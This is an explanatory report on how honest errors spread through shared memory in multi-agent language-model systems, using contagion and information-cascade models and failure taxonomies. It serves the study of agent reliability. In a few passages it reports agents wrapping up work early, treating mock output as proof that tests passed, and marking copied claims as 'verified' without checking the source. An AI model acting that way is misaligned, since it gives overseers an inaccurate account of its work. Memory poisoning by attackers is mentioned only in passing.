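# Cascading errors through shared memory in multi-agent language model systems

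## How agents share memory and how a mistake gets into it

In a team of AI agents, a cascading error is a false statement that one agent writes down by mistake and others accept, build on and pass along. AI companies now offer such teams for programming and research jobs that are too long or too broad for one model. The agents coordinate mostly by reading each other's plans, notes, messages and summaries. A mistake in any of these can reach every agent that relies on it, and quite possibly none of them has seen enough of the job to recognise it.

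### Why agents write things down

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program gives the model its instructions, a set of tools (such as a search engine or a calendar) and the record of what it has done so far. The model produces the next action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. Words like "reads" and "plans" are shorthand here. They describe outputs that would count as planning in a person, and imply nothing about human-like thought behind them, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

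Everything the model considers at one time has to fit into its context window, which has a maximum length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the window of Anthropic's strongest public model as one million tokens, roughly 700,000 English words. Every web page, log and file that an agent opens also takes up space in the window, and the model processes the whole record again at each turn of the loop. At the list price of $8 per million input tokens, one pass over a full window costs $8, before the large discount for text that the provider has already cached.

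Quality can also drop well before the window is full. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about agents that build whole applications over several hours, found that models lost coherence as the record grew, and that one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started wrapping up its work early as it neared its perceived limit. The two usual remedies are compaction, which summarises the older part of the record so the same agent can continue, and a reset, which clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff note. Either way, the agent works from a short text in place of some or all of the full record. Newer models need less of this, and the engineer stopped using resets with Claude Opus 4.5. But people also give newer models bigger jobs, and forty agents that each use 30,000 tokens use 1.2 million in total, more than a million-token window holds.

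In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and exchange results. Each has its own context window, so together they can work with more text than one agent could, which the programmer Simon Willison regards as the key benefit. Often one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work, assigns subtasks and collects the results, while the others usually don't see the whole task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a network of computers in which each machine works from local memory and none has access to the state of the whole. Agents can share what they find only as text. An agent may also need to store its own plan outside its context window. In the research system that Anthropic describes in *How we built our multi agent research system*, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start, because the software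 truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) states that for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." But a false sentence in a file that the whole team reads becomes part of the information every member works from.

### Where the writing goes

Shared memory here means any text store that several agents read and at least one writes. The simplest form is a message pool, where agents post messages for others to pick up. Messages usually keep their original wording and the sender's name. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a narrower variant in an experimental team mode of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file that its teammates write to. The software checks only the format of each entry and discards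 those that don't match, so a false message in the correct format is delivered unchanged.

In a common workspace, all agents read and write the same record. The idea is much older than language models. In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s, independent modules posted partial results and hypotheses to a central store, the blackboard, where other modules could refine or refute them. In the 1980s researchers turned this into a general design for expert systems. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds it as a test bed for language model agents. Its blackboard is append-only, so agents can add a correction but cannot remove the mistake.

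Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, went further and gave their agents no memory except the shared blackboard. In each round, a control agent picks which agents act next. Each chosen agent receives the entire blackboard as its prompt and writes its output back. The team settles on an answer after at most four rounds. One agent points out errors, another looks for contradictions and has the agents involved discuss them, and a "cleaner" deletes whatever it judges useless or redundant. These roles can catch mistakes, but the agent that looks for contradictions will miss a false statement if nothing else on the blackboard contradicts it. And if the cleaner deletes a source as redundant, the agents can no longer use it to check the statements based on it.

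Many coding agents share memory through plain files. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes the "Ralph loop", in which a short script takes the next unfinished task from a list, adds any lasting notes, calls the agent, runs tests, appends what happened to a progress file and starts over. A statement in a plan file becomes an instruction, which a statement in a message may not. In Claude Code's team mode, marking a task as complete automatically releases the tasks that were waiting for it, so a wrong "completed" can lead other agents to build on work that hasn't been done. When a teammate in planning mode submits a plan, the software approves it on arrival without a review by the lead agent, although the usual permission prompts still apply to the edits that follow. An Anthropic engineer built a system in which one agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.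 The engineer told that agent to avoid technical detail because an error there would cascade into everything built from the specification.

An orchestrator starts a subagent for a single subtask. The subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*. Summaries are meant to leave out detail, and a summary may keep a figure but omit its source or how doubtful it was, because including those takes more space.

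A retrieval database splits documents into chunks and answers a query with the chunks most similar to it. Similarity doesn't measure accuracy, so a chunk with the wrong date matches a question about the date as well as a chunk with the right one, and a correction worded differently may never be retrieved. Like note files, these databases often outlast the task that filled them and become persistent memory, which agents read months later while doing other work.

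### A misread date

Suppose a team of agents is organising a workshop in Lisbon. The venue's confirmation letter gives the date as 04/05/2027, which in Portugal means 4 May. The agent that handles the correspondence reads the date in the American order, as 5 April, and writes "Venue confirmed for 5 April" in the shared plan. A second agent, the scheduler, opens the plan, counts back four weeks and sets the invitations for 8 March. A third agent writes a summary for the orchestrator from the plan and the schedule, without opening the letter. The summary gives both dates and names no source. A checker compares the summary with the plan, finds that they agree, and marks the workshop date as verified.

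The sentence in the plan is the *seed error*, the first false statement in the chain. The term also covers errors that experimenters plant on purpose. The scheduler *adopts* the error by counting back from 5 April. An agent adopts a false statement when it asserts it as its own or relies on it, and only *mentions* the statement when it repeats it without doing either. If the scheduler had written "the plan has 5 April, but a Portuguese venue probably means 4 May", its output would have contained the false date but helped the team. Counting the outputs that contain the wrong date doesn't distinguish adoptions from mentions.

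The scheduler took an error from shared memory that it had not written, which is *contamination*. The scheduler and the summariser then repeated the date in their own writing, and this spread of contamination from agent to agent is a *cascade*. By the end, all four agents hold that the date is 5 April, and no later step is due to recheck it. A lasting state in which most of a team holds the same false statement is a *false consensus*. Mathematical models define false consensus and adoption more exactly.

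The checker's mistake is easy to miss because comparing documents seems responsible. Agreement between two documents is evidence for a claim only if they would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. This summary was written from the plan, so it would match the plan about as often whether the plan's date was right or wrong. The match shows that the summariser copied correctly, but it is almost no evidence of when the workshop is. The file is now marked "verified", however, which gives the next reader more reason to trust the date than the scheduler had. Only the letter could have settled the date, and a note of the date's *provenance* (who wrote it down, when, and on what evidence) would have pointed the checker to it.

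Reid and colleagues give a similar invented example, set in a factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units at rush prices. They argue that a human colleague might question such a number, while an agent typically accepts it. A hypothetical case can't show how typical that is. The example also suits their argument because a sanity check would catch the error. A workshop date of 5 April looks normal, and a human scheduler who had only the plan would probably have used it too.

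False consensus occurs in real results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all of Han and Zhang's agents ended in agreement on 89.8% of the questions, while a vote among them gave the right answer on 85.2%. They must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 4.6% of the questions, about one in 22. These figures don't show whether the agents copied one agent's mistake from the blackboard or each made the same mistake independently, which is quite possible when the whole team runs on just two underlying models.

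The errors described here are unintentional. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the store to steer the agents, is a separate security problem, and Nakamura and colleagues treat it as one.

### Factored cognition and HCH

Years before teams of agents were practical, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, asked how well thinking works when many workers each do a small part. Ought (2018), a non-profit research group, called this the question of *factored cognition*, or whether people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces. In Ought's scheme, a person works on one question in a workspace for about 15 minutes and can answer it, take notes on a scratchpad or ask sub-questions. A different person answers each sub-question in another workspace and may ask further sub-questions, which forms a tree. Workspaces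 exchange only questions and answers, but these messages may include pointers, references that a worker can open, to things as large as a book.

The isolation is meant to keep hidden understanding from building up in anyone's head, so that each step is visible and a machine can learn to imitate it. Ought hoped that any bad outcome would then have to come from a sequence of steps that humans endorsed, but conceded that this was far from a guarantee. The Lisbon team's example suggests that such steps can still lead to a bad outcome, since most people would endorse both the scheduling and the summary given what each agent had in front of it.

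Paul Christiano, a member of Ought's board, had already described an idealised version. Imagine a human, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine to consult. Hugh is then consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and it fits on one line:

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to question Q, given access to HCH.

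Christiano meant HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgement. He left open whether systems that approximate it would be as capable as their components allow, and whether they would keep reflecting that judgement. Nobody can run HCH itself, but a finite version is a tree of workers who each see very little. With two sub-questions per worker, a tree of ten levels has 1,023 workspaces. If workers err once in a thousand times, each tree will contain about one wrong answer on average.

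A worker further up the chain of delegation is poorly placed to catch a mistake in an answer it receives. A full check means going over everything the answerer went over, and there would have been little need to delegate if that fitted into one workspace. The worker can open a pointer and read a sample, or it can ask another worker to check, but then it has to trust another short answer.

Concepts are harder still. Ought gives the example of a problem from halfway through a maths textbook. An ordinary reader has by then solved many easier problems and learned what the terms mean and which results look wrong. A worker with 15 minutes gets a written definition. If it is slightly off, the worker lacks the experience to notice, and the answers based on it may all be consistent with one another. Ought's speaker admitted to not quite knowing how to replace that slow learning, but suggested starting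 by spelling out the meaning of each term in explicit, nested statements. An agent that joins a project from a handoff note is in much the same position as that worker, because the summary of earlier work and the list of finished tasks are practically all it has.

Ought's workers are safer in one respect than a team with a common plan. A wrong answer in the tree goes to whoever asked for it and moves up from there. A worker on another branch who gets the same question hasn't seen that answer and may reach a different one, which would reveal the mistake. But a tree of this size takes a lot of labour, and Ought's first step towards automation was to store what each worker did and reuse it whenever the identical situation came up again. This saves a great deal of work but removes part of the protection, because the second branch then receives the first worker's answer without anyone thinking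 the question through again.

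## Mathematical models of how an error spreads

### Serial reliability

The simplest model ignores shared memory and treats a job as a sequence of steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time, and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts. At p = 0.999, a hundred steps all succeed about 90% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, presents this model as the textbook explanation of why long jobs fail.

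Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025), in *The Future is Agentic*, give a version for teams. If agent i's message is wrong with probability p_i after all checks, the chance that at least one of k messages is wrong is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k).

For five agents at 2% each, the formula gives just under 10%. It assumes that messages go wrong independently, which seems inconsistent with the same passage's description of errors spreading because one agent's message determines the next.

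Neither formula accounts for correction. Suppose a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten and the agent repairs them. The success rate per step effectively rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the hundred-step job succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Adding a second such check would let through only one mistake in a hundred if its misses were independent of the first's, but it would add nothing if it missed the same mistakes.

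Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on questions with three wrong options each. By chance, two models that are both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time. The actual rate was well above that, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models, and it was higher among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

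A single agent's errors also depend on each other. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines self-conditioning, in which a model errs more often once its context contains its own earlier errors. From annotated failures on three agent benchmarks, the researchers estimated that something similar happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, though they warn that judging single steps on these tasks is subjective. Self-conditioning makes recovery after the first error less likely, and by then other agents may be reading that error too. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on how often the agent errs when its context contains no earlier errors.

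### The contagion model

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of an error with the kind of equations that epidemiologists use for infections. They follow one false statement through a team of agents, round by round. An agent relies on the statement if the agent's conclusion would no longer hold without that statement. The adoption probability s_i(t) is the chance that agent i has adopted the statement in round t, and the coverage S(t) is the average of s_i(t) over all agents. False consensus occurs when S(t) rises above a chosen level and stays there for a set number of rounds.

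The model has two parameters. The transmission probability β is the chance that one teammate who holds the false statement leads a given reader to adopt it within a round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the statement in a round, whether it forgets it, notices the mistake or runs an outside check. From one round to the next,

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·f_i(t).

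The first term covers an agent that already held the statement and kept it. The second covers one that didn't hold it and now adopts it from a teammate, which happens with probability

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β·s_j(t)),

where the product runs over every teammate j whose output agent i reads. Each factor is the chance that one teammate fails to pass the error on, so the product is the chance that all of them fail. If β is 0.37, one teammate who certainly holds the error convinces a reader 37% of the time, and four such teammates do so 84% of the time. This treats the four as separate attempts, even if all of them copied the same sentence from the same file.

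Early on, all the probabilities are small and their products are negligible. The equations then simplify to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)·I + β·A]·s(t).

Here s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, I is the identity matrix (which leaves a list unchanged), and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by A again and again ends up scaling the list by a fixed average factor per round. That factor is the spectral radius ρ(A), formally the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. In a mesh of five agents, each error has four readers every round, so ρ(A) = 4. In a star, the hub passes the error to four workers and each worker passes it back to the hub, which makes four copies in two rounds, or a doubling per round, so ρ(A) = 2. The whole system grows by a factor of 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) per round, and this exceeds 1 when

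β·ρ(A) > δ.

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per topology, and searched for the pair of values that best reproduced the coverage. The table gives their results, with ρ(A) calculated from their graph definitions.

| Topology | β | δ | Final coverage | ρ(A) | β·ρ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 1.34 |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 | 1.48 |
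| One-way chain ("layered") | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with random links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 |

Taken literally, a δ of 0.025 means that an agent drops the error about once in forty rounds, and a δ of 0 means that it never does. These values are weak evidence that agents fail to correct errors, because the experiment could hardly have produced anything else. Its "false statement" was a random codeword with no meaning, so no agent had a reason to dispute it. A program counted an agent as infected when its output contained the exact string, which measures mentions rather than adoption. Once all five agents had produced the codeword, the researchers also filled in the remaining rounds as infected, so an agent that dropped it afterwards would not have shown up. A close fit is not much of a test either, since the model has two free parameters and only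 four coverage values to match. The team's separate runs with a plausible false notice are better evidence of weak correction, because five of six agent frameworks ended with every agent contaminated.

### Where the threshold fails

On the one-way chain, β·ρ(A) is 0 and δ is 0.005, so the criterion predicts that the error will fade, but it reached 92% coverage. According to the paper's appendix, each agent's output goes only to the next agent, so backward links can't explain this result.

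ρ(A) measures growth by circulation, in which an error returns to agents further up and spreads again. On a one-way chain the error never returns, but it can still spread widely in a single pass. With β = 0.92, it reaches the second agent 92% of the time, the third 85% and the fifth 72%, for an average coverage of 85% including the first agent. In the simplified equations the error eventually fades, but only by half a percent per round, and the run lasted five rounds.

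The fitted curve for the chain also matches total coverage better than it can match the codeword's path from agent to agent. Xie and colleagues start every agent in the model at the average coverage after round one. The first agent in the chain reads from no other agent, so its modeled probability of carrying the codeword can only fall from there. In the real runs, however, the codeword must usually have entered at the first agent, because coverage could not otherwise have passed 80%.

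The omission matters because many teams are pipelines, in which a planner hands over to a programmer and the programmer to a reviewer. For these teams, the criterion wrongly indicates that they are safe. A related theorem in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) includes the missing condition, irreducibility, which means that every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly. Pipelines don't meet this condition because the reviewer can't influence the planner.

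The criterion can also mislead in the other direction. When Xie and colleagues filtered the messages of a star-shaped team, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07. The team was still above the threshold, but coverage ended at only 18% because the error spread slowly and the run was short. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis and say it should not be used as a calibrated predictor of risk.

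### How constant is β?

In Xie and colleagues' equations, an agent that has just recovered is as easy to mislead as before. Niu and colleagues add a corrected state, in which an agent has rejected the claim and keeps the evidence against it. The agent stays immune until it loses that evidence, which might happen when compaction drops the correction from its record. In the simplest case, an error spreads if q·τ·ρ(A) exceeds 1. Here q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim instead of rejecting it, and τ is the exposure that one link carries while the sender holds the error.

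Whether extra links are dangerous depends on how they change τ. If each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, every new link weakens that sender's other links, and the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links. The fits for the star and the mesh look a little like this, since β·ρ(A) is almost the same in both even though the mesh has 20 links and the star has 8. Two fits to a codeword can't settle the question, and a shared file probably behaves differently because a sentence in it is as clear to the fiftieth reader as to the first.

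Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and teammates who held the error sent reports marked 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the answer with the higher stated reliability, or answered "unsure" at a tie. On average, a third of the exposed agents adopted the error, regardless of how many links the team had. Because the stated reliabilities determined the outcome, the experiment provides little evidence about how easily agents adopt errors without such labels.

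An average adoption rate can hide differences between agents. A rate of one third may mean that every agent adopts the error a third of the time, or that a third of the agents always adopt it. In the first case, under the contagion equations with no recovery, the error would eventually reach every agent. In the second, where agents follow the reliability rule, it would never spread beyond the two agents with the weakest sources.

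*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated social networks, where each agent sees how many of the accounts it follows have shared a post and decides whether to share it too. No single response curve described these decisions, because they depended on the agent's local context. But when the researchers measured the response in that context, equations of this general type predicted which posts would spread and how many initial sharers they needed. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives each pair of agents its own strength of influence, which can change from round to round. This is more realistic than using one β for the whole team, but with five agents it requires estimating 20 values instead of a single one.

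### A store that keeps the error

So far the model has included errors only in agents and their messages, but a file or database can still contain an error after every agent has discarded it. The calculation below, which is this report's own and uses illustrative numbers, adds such a store to the model.

Let n agents share a store. In each round, an agent that holds the error writes it there with probability w, and an agent that doesn't hold it adopts a stored copy with probability r. Agents recover at rate δ, as before. The store loses each copy at rate γ, because someone deletes or corrects it or because it expires. Let x be the probability that a given agent holds the error and y the expected number of copies in the store. While both are small,

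x(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)·x(t) + r·y(t)

y(t+1) ≈ (1 − γ)·y(t) + n·w·x(t).

The threshold follows from tracking a single copy. It lasts 1/γ rounds on average and wins over n·r agents in each, which makes n·r/γ adopters. Each adopter holds the error for 1/δ rounds and writes w copies per round, or w/δ in all. One copy therefore leads to n·w·r/(γ·δ) further copies, and the error grows when

n·w·r > γ·δ.

If nobody purges the store, γ is 0 and so is the right-hand side. A team is then above the threshold if its agents sometimes write the error to the store and sometimes adopt it from there. This holds however quickly the agents correct themselves, because their recovery doesn't remove the error from the store.

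Suppose five agents have w = r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, so that an agent drops the error after two and a half rounds on average. Then n·w·r is 0.05, and the error dies out only if γ exceeds 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, which means that false entries must last less than eight rounds on average. With ten agents, γ must exceed 0.25, and false entries must last less than four rounds on average. Doubling the number of agents doubles the required purging rate because twice as many agents can adopt each entry and write it down again. If every entry vanished after one round, like a message that agents read once, γ would be 1, which is eight times the threshold for five agents, and the error would die out.

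Being above the threshold doesn't guarantee a false consensus. Suppose a single copy of the error stays in the store forever and no agent writes another. Each agent then holds the error r/(r + δ) = 20% of the time, so in a team of five, an average of one agent holds it at any moment. With ten copies, if each counts as a separate attempt, each agent holds the error 62% of the time.

Purging also has a drawback, because a rule that deletes old entries without checking them removes correct ones at the same rate as false ones. A memory that loses everything after four rounds is of little use. The team needs a high γ for false entries only, which requires someone to find them. An append-only blackboard has γ = 0 by design, so an appended correction can help only by lowering r, and only if the agents read it. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo also model shared memory as a set that gains each new message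 and loses none. They describe the long-term result as "memory drift", in which a wrong fact about a user affects every later request until someone corrects it.

### Information cascades

In all of these equations, a true statement can spread just as a false one does. Economists have studied a case in which truth has an advantage, because everyone reasons well from honest evidence, yet the group can still settle on the wrong answer. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) both describe this case. An information cascade begins when the best choice for someone who has seen what others chose is to copy them, whatever that person's own information suggests.

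*Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) recounts a laboratory game by Anderson and Holt in which two matching guesses are enough to start a cascade. An urn holds three marbles, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red, with equal probability. Players take turns to draw a marble in private, put it back, and announce which colour they think is in the majority. Suppose the first two players each draw red and guess red, and the third draws blue. Each draw favours its own colour by 2 to 1, so the three draws together favour red by 2 to 1, and the third player should guess red. The fourth player realises that the third would have guessed red with any marble, and so learns nothing from that guess. This leaves the fourth player in the same position as the third, as it does every later player, so they all guess red.

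If the majority is in fact blue, the first two draws are both red one time in nine and both blue four times in nine. A mixed pair cancels out and the game in effect starts again (assuming that players with evenly balanced evidence go by their own marble). So one game in five ends in a wrong cascade, no matter how many people play. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, assume that such players toss a coin instead. The chance of a correct cascade is then

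p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

where p is the accuracy of a single draw. For the urn, p is 2/3 and the result is 71%, barely better than the 67% that a player achieves alone. If the players announced their marbles instead of their guesses, a large group would almost certainly get the answer right.

An agent can write its conclusion to shared memory, which is like announcing a guess, or write the evidence it saw, which is like announcing the marble it drew. "Venue confirmed for 5 April" is a conclusion, while "the letter gives the date as 04/05/2027" is evidence. Other agents can draw their own conclusions from the evidence, but if the agent records only its conclusion, they can only decide whether to follow it.

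The order of speaking matters too. If the players know that the first is slightly better informed than the rest, the second already does best to copy the first, and the whole group ends up relying on one person's evidence. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which limits this kind of influence. In many agent teams, by contrast, the orchestrator writes the plan before any other agent has looked at the material.

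A cascade of this kind is also fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence it rests on. In the urn game, one blue marble drawn in full view would make the next player's guess depend on their own draw again. But an agent reading a plan often can't tell whether a statement in it rests on two observations or twenty, so it can't judge how much weight to give one contrary observation.

### Do language model agents fit the theory?

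*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that the agents it models start to herd after a finite time and then disregard their own observations. The result applies to real agents only to the extent that the model's assumptions hold, and several of them are doubtful.

The theory assumes that errors in private evidence are independent. If copies of one model misread the same letter in the same way, that assumption fails, and the team would not reach the truth even if every agent shared all its private evidence. The theory also assumes that people know how reliable each other's evidence is. Experimenters can provide this information. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) had a model act as an investment analyst and stated in the prompt that its private information and its colleagues' judgements were each 70% accurate.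 A notes file rarely includes such figures.

Language models also do not weigh evidence as the theory requires. *Steering the Herd* (2025) found that they react too little to private evidence that agrees with their prior belief and too much to private evidence that contradicts it. As a result, a cascade among them needs a stronger public belief to start than one among ideal reasoners. An agent that has opened the letter might therefore resist the plan better than the theory predicts.

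Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, got a less reassuring result from a much larger experiment. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Only some groups saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Across 13 models, seeing these counts shifted recommendations away from the agents' independent judgement about nine times as much as in a well-known experiment with people, and about four times as much when popular songs also came first in the list. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, herded less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ranked list.

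In 15 of 16 groups, people's later choices also moved back towards the songs that people liked when choosing independently, while the models showed no consistent recovery. The comparison is loose, because the people listened to real recordings and could sample as many as they wanted. Songs also have no correct rating, so these results are evidence of herding and only indirect evidence of error.

The two findings are compatible if the popularity counts had much of their effect before an agent read any lyrics. The agents could see the counts while choosing their four titles, so a song with an early lead got more readers and therefore more chances of a recommendation. A person in the economists' model has private evidence and sensibly sets it aside, but an agent that skips a song never obtains that evidence, and neither did the Lisbon checker, who never opened the letter. Bikhchandani and colleagues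 note that cascades become more likely when people have to pay for their own information. For an agent, opening the original document takes tokens and time, while the summary is already in its context window.

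## What failure taxonomies of multi-agent systems record

We have to observe real agents to know whether they rely on each other's conclusions in this way. Researchers have recorded thousands of runs of multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into taxonomies, which are lists of named and defined types. If honest errors often spread through teams, these lists should include a type for that and a count of how often it happens. The best-known list has no such type, and newer ones cover parts of this spread under several names.

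### MAST

Researchers build failure taxonomies from traces, the full logs of runs with every message, tool call and result. The usual method comes from sociology. They read some traces without a fixed list of failure types, describe each problem in their own words, and merge descriptions that seem to mean the same thing. They continue until new traces reveal no new types, then write definitions and test whether different people label the same trace the same way.

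In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by reading 150 traces closely. They identified 14 types of failure, which they call modes. Because reading traces is slow, they used a language model to label the larger collection. The published dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, and each trace is marked yes or no for every mode.

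When several people labelled the same traces, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If two people each find a certain mode in 10% of traces, they will agree on 82% of traces by chance alone, and a κ of 0.88 means that they actually agree on about 98%. The language model's κ against the human labels was 0.77, or about 96% agreement in the same example. Both values are good, though the 0.88 rests on only 15 traces. They also show only that annotators apply the definitions consistently. Two people can agree perfectly that a mode is present in a run that failed for some other reason.

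The table lists the modes with their shares in the October 2025 version of the paper.

| Category | Mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
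| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

An earlier version gave 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures. In both versions the percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels, not of all runs. If every failed run had one verification failure and three failures of other kinds, verification would make up 25% of the labels, close to the published 23.5%, even though it failed in every run.

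The models in the dataset, such as GPT-4o, are also old by now. Some of the most common failure modes, such as repeating finished steps or failing to stop when they should, look like weaknesses of models from that period. The percentages are therefore probably more out of date than the list of modes.

### Where the misread date would go

None of the 14 modes covers a false belief shared by several agents. The Lisbon team shows what happens when an annotator has to file such a case under the existing modes.

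An annotator might call the first agent's misreading a failure to ask for clarification, since the date was ambiguous, but the agent showed no sign of finding it unclear. No failure mode fits the scheduler's step, because its job was to rely on the date in the plan. The summariser left out the source of the date, which resembles withholding information, but it had never opened the letter and so had little to withhold. Only the checker's error has an obvious label, incorrect verification, because the checker compared two documents that had the same origin.

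The run would therefore count as one bad check at the end. A tester that approved a faulty program no other agent had read would get the same label. MAST has a mode for agents that ignore a teammate's input but none for agents that follow it too readily, and the second problem is much harder to see in a trace. An ignored message appears in the log as a request without a proper response, but when four agents accept a wrong date, the log looks like that of a team working well, and the annotator has to go back to the letter to find the error.

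Real cases are similarly split across categories. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a planning agent took mock output as proof that the tests had passed, and they classified this as disobeying the role specification and withholding information. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for agent teams, links hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) to three MAST modes: restarting the conversation, drifting off the task, and a mismatch between reasoning and action.

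*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had teams of agents estimate probabilities, then classified three of their failures using MAST. In a pipeline, later agents stated a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance, which the paper classed as a verification failure. In a team whose members criticised each other's work, a correct minority gave up its view, which it classed as a communication failure. In a third team, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which fitted no single MAST mode. In all three teams, agents relied on something they should have questioned, but anyone counting the MAST labels would see three unrelated problems.

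### Errors that survive discussion

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built their taxonomy around influence between agents. They used multi-agent debate, in which agents try to settle on one answer to a question over several rounds. The agents first answered independently, then revised their answers after seeing the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. Debates usually ran for up to five rounds in all, and a moderator chose the answer if the agents still disagreed. The agents were open-weight models of very different sizes, and the questions covered subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming.

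Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy covers the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. It excludes the other 332, which ended after the first round, presumably in most cases because all the agents immediately gave the same wrong answer. If so, those agents reached a false consensus without influencing each other, which would have made these debates a useful comparison.

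The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance and used language models to help develop the detailed types. One model summarised each failed debate and described the errors in it. Their software then merged similar descriptions, grouped those that fitted no existing category, and split types that had grown too large. To check the taxonomy, three people described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed debates before seeing it, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched one of its detailed types.

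A failure of recovery or correction occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates. This means that an error, a disagreement or an opportunity for correction appeared and the group did not repair it or keep the better-supported answer. Because every debate in this collection ended with a wrong answer, any that contained a disagreement or a visible error automatically meets most of this definition. A much lower figure would therefore be surprising.

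Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more informative. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 debates that had ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successes and failures, and errors in using tools or evidence occurred in 39% of successes and 38% of failures. The large differences came later. "Persistent wrong framing", in which agents keep to a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a correction or an alternative, appeared in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Premature consensus, in which agents agree without verifying the answer independently, appeared in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. The researchers conclude that success depends on whether a team recovers from its mistakes, since nearly all teams make some.

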